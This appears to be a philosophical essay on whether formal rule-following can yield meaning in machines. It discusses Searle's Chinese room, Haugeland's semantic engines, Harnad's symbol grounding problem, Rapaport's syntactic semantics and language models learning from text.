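McCarthy's co-author Patrick Hayes soon suggested defining cognitive science as the continuing effort to prove Searle wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Chinese room argument as a challenge to functionalism in general and calls it probably the most widely discussed argument of its kind. The replies from 1980 remain the standard ones, and none has won general agreement.

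Programs have changed much more than the arguments have. In his response to Schank, Searle said that he was not even sure anyone could write a program that gave the right answers about Chinese stories. Language models now do this routinely, which removes his doubt but doesn't affect his argument, because he had assumed from the start that the answers would be perfect. With enough time and paper, the man in the room could do a language model's arithmetic by hand and still not read a word of Chinese. Anyone who thinks that the model understands still has to say, as McCarthy did, that something other than the man understands.

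## Whether meaning comes with formal rule-following

Searle later restated his argument without the Chinese room. The version that Dennett (1987) quotes in *Fast Thinking* has three premises: programs are purely formal (*syntactic*); syntax alone is not enough for *semantics*, or what symbols mean; and minds have contents that mean something. Searle concluded that having a program is not enough for having a mind. He thought the second premise was rather obvious and that the room was only a reminder of it.

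Logic gives some reason to question that premise, because rules can ignore what sentences mean and still never lead from true sentences to a false one. Haugeland thought this discovery inspired the whole project of AI.

### Adding without numbers

*Semantic Engines* (Haugeland, 1981) compares a *formal system* to a game. We define one by specifying its *tokens* (the pieces), a starting position and the moves that the rules allow. Nothing else matters to the game, including what the pieces are made of. Peg solitaire would be the same game with marbles, or with helicopters on a large enough board.

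Here is a small formal system. Its tokens are lines made of the letters o, J and K, and it starts with the line "o J o K oo". It has two rules, and each lets us write a new line by changing an old one:

- *Rule 1.* Add an o to the left group and an o to the right group.
- *Rule 2.* Add an o to the middle group and an o to the right group.

A player could write these lines:

1. o J o K oo (the start)
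2. oo J o K ooo (by rule 1)
3. ooo J o K oooo (by rule 1)
4. ooo J oo K ooooo (by rule 2)

If each group stands for the number of o's in it, J for "plus" and K for "equals", the lines become 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 + 2 = 5. No sequence of moves can produce a false sum, because the first line is true and each rule adds one to both sides. A child who had never heard of addition could follow the rules and write only correct sums.

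### The motto and its premises

Haugeland summed up this result in a motto: "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself." He repeated it in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. When someone uses the motto to argue that a machine can handle meanings, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The starting lines are true under some *interpretation*, a systematic specification of what the tokens mean.
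2. The rules are *truth-preserving* under that interpretation, so they lead from true lines only to true lines.
3. So every line that the rules can produce is true under that interpretation.
4. A machine can apply the rules by the shapes of the tokens alone.
5. So a machine can produce truths without anyone guiding it.
6. So the machine's tokens mean what the interpretation says they mean.

Given the first two lines, logic guarantees the third, and the computer contributes the fourth. Haugeland called a computer an *automatic formal system*, a device that moves the tokens by itself. He used *semantic engine*, a term he took from Dennett, for an automatic formal system whose tokens also make sense under an interpretation.

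Automation is hard because rules usually allow several moves and the machine has to pick one. Haugeland called this the *control problem*. A machine that always used rule 1, for example, would write true sums forever and never reach 2 + 2 = 4. In chess, with about 32 legal moves in an average position, looking five full moves ahead means considering around 10¹⁵ possibilities. Narrowing the choice to three moves each time would reduce that to 59,049. But no known rule for narrowing the choice is both practical and safe, so the machine has to use rules of thumb, and it can lose its queen even when it follows them correctly.

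The guarantee that logical rules preserve truth covers very little of what people do with language. Questions, promises and jokes are neither true nor false, and a true remark can still be a senseless reply. Haugeland therefore also wanted the machine to draw obvious conclusions, report correctly on what its sensors detect, and give answers that bear on the question. He knew of no rules that preserve good sense in the way logic preserves truth, and considered this one of the deepest challenges facing cognitive science.

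The last line of the argument is also weak because the earlier lines don't establish that there is only one interpretation, or that this interpretation is the machine's and not just ours.

### The same marks about trains

We can read the o's, J's and K's in other ways that keep the strings true. For example, a group of o's could stand for that many 2s multiplied together, so that o is 2, oo is 4 and ooo is 8, and J could mean "times". Or a group could stand for a train with that many coaches, and J could mean "coupled to".

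| Line | As addition | As multiplication | As trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| o J o K oo | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | One coach coupled to one coach makes a two-coach train |
| ooo J oo K ooooo | 3 + 2 = 5 | 8 × 4 = 32 | Three coaches coupled to two make a five-coach train |

Every line the rules produce is true whether the tokens are read as describing sums, products or railways. If truth determines what the tokens mean, they are about all three at once.

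Haugeland nevertheless thought that a good interpretation is special. He imagined a machine that prints apparent gibberish such as "=5=1÷". Its fifteen symbols are the ten digits and five signs of arithmetic, and we can reassign their usual meanings among them in over a trillion ways. Under one scheme the line reads 9 ÷ 9 = 8, and the machine's other lines are also false. Under another it reads 1 + 1 = 2, and all the other lines are true as well. This scheme also lets us predict what the machine will print. After "7401", which means "9 − 6 =", we can expect the symbol for three.

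This is good evidence that the second scheme captures something real, much as a plausible message is evidence that we have solved a cryptogram. But Haugeland compared it with schemes that shuffle the same fifteen meanings, and nearly all of those produce nonsense. Interpretations based on multiplication or trains also pass his test because they have the same structure as addition. Someone who reads the symbols as being about trains can predict the system's next line as well as someone who reads them as being about numbers.

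### Original and borrowed meaning

Haugeland called meaning *derivative* if something has it only because somebody gives it that meaning, as with smoke signals and books. A thing has *original intentionality* if its states are about something in their own right. This is close to Searle's distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative intentionality, but Haugeland asked what a thing would have to be like to have the original kind. Unless the answer is magic, he thought, it must depend on the thing's structure and how it behaves in its surroundings. A book does nothing with the opinions printed in it. If a robot acted on its opinions, defended them and gave them up when it met contrary evidence, it would be much harder to regard their meaning as merely derivative.

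Haugeland divided critics of AI into two camps. Some hold that a machine could behave perfectly and still be a hollow shell, because it lacks consciousness, original intentionality or any stake in what happens to it. Others predict that formal machines will never behave that well. He compared the first criticism to saying that no drink made from coal tar would count as wine, however it tasted, and the second to saying that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine. He thought the second more likely to succeed. It was also riskier, because better machines could refute it, and later machines have made much of it look doubtful.

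Dennett rejected the idea that human brains have a kind of meaning that machines can only borrow. A nerve cell responds to the chemicals that reach it, whatever they signify. He therefore saw the brain as a *syntactic engine*, driven by form alone, that imitates a *semantic engine*, driven by meaning. He thought a real semantic engine was as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Haugeland used "semantic engine" more loosely, for any formal device that makes sense under an interpretation.

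If meanings never cause anything, it seems that Ann's belief that her flight leaves in five minutes cannot be why she runs. The adding system suggests an answer. Only the shapes determine what gets written next, but rule 1 adds an o on both sides of the K because I chose rules that would keep the sums true, and I would have thrown out a rule that made them false. What the marks mean explains why the system exists, though it has no part in any single step. In Dennett's account, natural selection and learning do for the brain what a designer does for a machine. That explains why form fits meaning, but it again raises the question of whether a history of selection can make a frog's state mistaken if a history of design can't do the same for a thermostat.

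Dennett also thought that a mind needs more than the right program. He imagined two machines running the same program, one of them built from beer cans and string and about a million times slower. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could control a body in real time. So he agreed with Searle that the brain's causal powers matter, but the power he had in mind was speed. He cited Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the time. He thought it possible, though far from proven, that no electronic machine would match that speed. Supercomputers have since passed that figure, so if the estimate was right, speed no longer separates brains from machines.

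### Meaning as a procedure

*Procedural semantics* was another theory of what gives a symbol its meaning. It held that the meaning of a phrase is a program, such as the search that SHRDLU built for "a big red block", and that understanding a sentence means *compiling* it, as a computer translates a programming language into instructions it can carry out.

Fodor attacked this idea in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Dennett describes the paper as a campaign against AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor argued that a theory of meaning should explain how words relate to the world, whereas AI researchers had offered accounts of how a machine organises symbols so that it can use language.

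Compiling replaces one set of symbols with another, and the new symbols need a meaning too. SHRDLU's program for "red" looks for facts that contain the symbol RED. Nothing in the program makes RED refer to a colour, since it would run identically if RED stood for heavy blocks. A defender could say that the chain of symbols should end in a procedure that uses a camera. That is a better theory, but the camera would then connect the word to the world, which compilation alone did not do.

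McDermott thought that AI researchers needed the logicians' sort of semantics for a more practical reason. In *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, McDermott (1978) recommended the method named after the logician Alfred Tarski. Researchers using it state what each symbol *denotes*, or stands for, and work out from this when each sentence is true. They can then ask whether a rule is *sound*, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood.

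One of McDermott's examples uses PTRANS, the Yale programs' symbol for moving something. Suppose a programmer wants to express that nothing moves unless somebody moves it, and writes roughly this rule: if a thing has been somewhere else, and nobody has ever moved it to a given place, then it has never been in that place. The rule fails for a lobster in a restaurant. Nobody ever moved the lobster to the sea, so the rule implies that it was never there. The notation had no way to mention particular times, and McDermott thought it would need one.

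He gave a more sinister example from a system in which the symbol SHOW marked a goal. An insurance company might add a rule to cancel John Doe's policy if anyone wants to know about his health. If a clerk then asks the program whose health is bad, the question matches the rule, and John loses his policy although nobody asked about him. The programmers had never settled what SHOW meant when a question names no one in particular, so they could not say whether the rule was sound.

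Tarski's method complements McDermott's renaming test because it requires a programmer to state the meaning he intends. But McDermott saw it as a tool for people analysing the robot, not a way to put meaning into the machine. Even the "wildest denotationalist", he wrote, had not proposed to put the semantics inside a robot's head. So on his account, the interpretation in the formalists' argument belongs to the designers, and the argument's last step fails without further support.

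### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad, the editor who had published Searle's paper, asked what must be added to formal rules for symbols to have meaning. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters leads only to others, and the learner never reaches one he understands. If he already knows another language, he might decipher it, but Harnad thought the task impossible if Chinese has to be his first language. He believed that a machine with nothing but symbols faces this harder version. The *symbol grounding problem* is how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

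It is not enough, he argued, to say that we should connect the symbols to the world in the right way, because finding the right way is most of the problem. His own proposal builds up from the senses:

1. *Icons.* The system keeps copies of what its sensors receive, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. Comparing copies lets it judge whether two things look alike.
2. *Categories.* It learns which features reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn this from examples labelled with their names.
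3. *Symbols.* The name "horse" attaches to that category, and the system can combine names into descriptions.

If a system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. "Zebra" gets its grounding from the other two words, although the system learned it entirely from symbols.

Grounding limits which readings of our adding system are reasonable. If a machine writes an o in the left group whenever an apple drops into one bin, and an o in the middle group whenever an apple drops into another, the reading about trains becomes perverse, since no train ever affects the machine. The reading about powers of two is still possible, but it requires counting three apples as eight.

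The proposal is less convincing for words such as "own" or "cancelled", which describe things with no characteristic look. Harnad would build these words up from grounded ones, but he did not show how, and defining "own" seems to require words like "right" and "sell" before reaching anything visible. His horse detector can also raise a familiar problem about error. If it accepts a mule, we say it has made a mistake, but we could say instead that its category was "horse or mule" all along. The labels in its training count against this second reading, but they came from people who already knew what "horse" means. Children learn many words in the same way, so this does not refute Harnad, but some of the detector's meaning still comes from the people who labelled its examples.

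Harnad conceded that his tests could not guarantee that a machine had subjective meaning. They require that the machine's symbols form a proper system and that the machine can pick out and describe everything the symbols refer to. If a machine passed them and its abilities matched ours, he thought, that was as close to a guarantee as anyone could get. He also said the problem concerns models of the mind and not AI in general, since an automatic dictionary can be useful without understanding itself.

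### Whether even the form is in the machine

Searle later thought his first argument had granted too much by allowing that computers handle symbols by their form. By 1990 he was arguing that form depends on an observer too, because physics contains voltages and molecules but no 0s, 1s or symbols, and somebody has to treat a voltage as a 1. He added that the wall behind him must contain some pattern of moving molecules that matches the steps of a word-processing program, so by the usual standard the wall is running that program.

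The wall example shows that matching one run of a program is too weak a standard. If we strike a different key, a computer will print a different letter, but the wall's molecules won't change in the corresponding way. Our adding machine treats every o the same way, whoever is watching, and would write a different line if we changed the previous one. Harnad similarly distinguished a thermostat, which behaves *in accordance with* a rule about 70 degrees without containing the rule, from a symbol system, which contains its rules as tokens that it can process.

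Searle was right that a physical object has more than one form. Haugeland held that one computer is many machines at once, a shuffler of bits at one level and a chess player at another, and that all of them are equally real. But this only lets us choose among several real patterns, and does not let us find any program we like in a wall.

Smith came to deny that computing is formal, although his knowledge representation hypothesis had relied on that word. He had already observed in 1982 that we explain even a calculator by what its parts stand for. We say that one part divides and another holds the sum. We could describe the calculator without mentioning numbers, but then we would miss why anyone arranged it that way. He also argued that real computers take part in the world that their symbols describe. For example, if an airline's whole computer system, including its clock, ran at half speed,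 every step would be formally the same, but the clock would be wrong and the last passengers would miss their flight.

Smith's point holds for clocks, sensors and printers, but it only partly helps the defenders of machine meaning. It shows that a working computer's tokens can get meaning from more than their shapes, but also that the motto never adequately described such a machine, because the airline has to take care of the clock separately.

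### Rapaport's defence of syntax

Rapaport thinks that syntax can be enough for meaning. *What Did You Mean by That?* (Rapaport, 2002) describes his theory, *syntactic semantics*, as a holistic theory of how computers can think, in which a symbol's meaning is its role in the whole network of symbols. Semantics normally relates two separate things, such as words and horses. But a thinker never has the horse in its head. It has an internal symbol for the word and another internal state produced by seeing the horse. Both are inside one system, and the relation between them depends only on how that system links its parts, so it is syntactic too.

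This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people have direct contact with meanings that machines lack. If Ann's understanding of "horse" consists of links between the word and input from her eyes, a machine with a camera could have similar links. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected that, on theories of this type, no two people would mean the same thing, because no two people have exactly the same network. Rapaport answered that people can negotiate, correcting misunderstandings until their meanings are close enough. People do this all the time, as when someone asks for the water in the refrigerator and explains that he wants to drink it.

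The theory does worse with our adding system. The o's play the same role whether they stand for numbers or coaches, so their role cannot settle which they stand for. Rapaport can say that three letters and two rules are too few to fix a meaning, and that a network as rich as Ann's would leave no practical alternative interpretation. That is probably true, but only because part of her network responds to horses, and that response depends on where the horses are as well as on the links in her head. Rapaport also makes a more modest claim in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, that cognition is *computable*, whether or not human brains do it by computing. Someone could accept this and still think that a computation needs to be connected to the world before its symbols are about anything.

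### Learning from text alone

Harnad's dictionary example is more realistic now than it was in 1990. He added in a note that the learner would do no better with the whole of Chinese literature, and language models have now learned mainly from that much text. He also expected ungrounded programs to make obvious mistakes, such as treating a telephone as gone once someone hangs up and leaves the room. Current models rarely make that kind of mistake. So either text supplies more grounding than Harnad thought, or a system needs less grounding to use language well.

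Text arguably supplies some meaning. People who can see horses wrote it, so its patterns depend indirectly on horses, much as a written record of temperatures depends on the weather. In a small example, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves developed an internal pattern for the colour of each tile. But it could not have learned from the lists that the game involves a board. Haugeland pointed out that peg solitaire is formally the same as a game of moving 33 marked dominoes between two baskets, and a version of Othello played with baskets could likewise produce the same lists.
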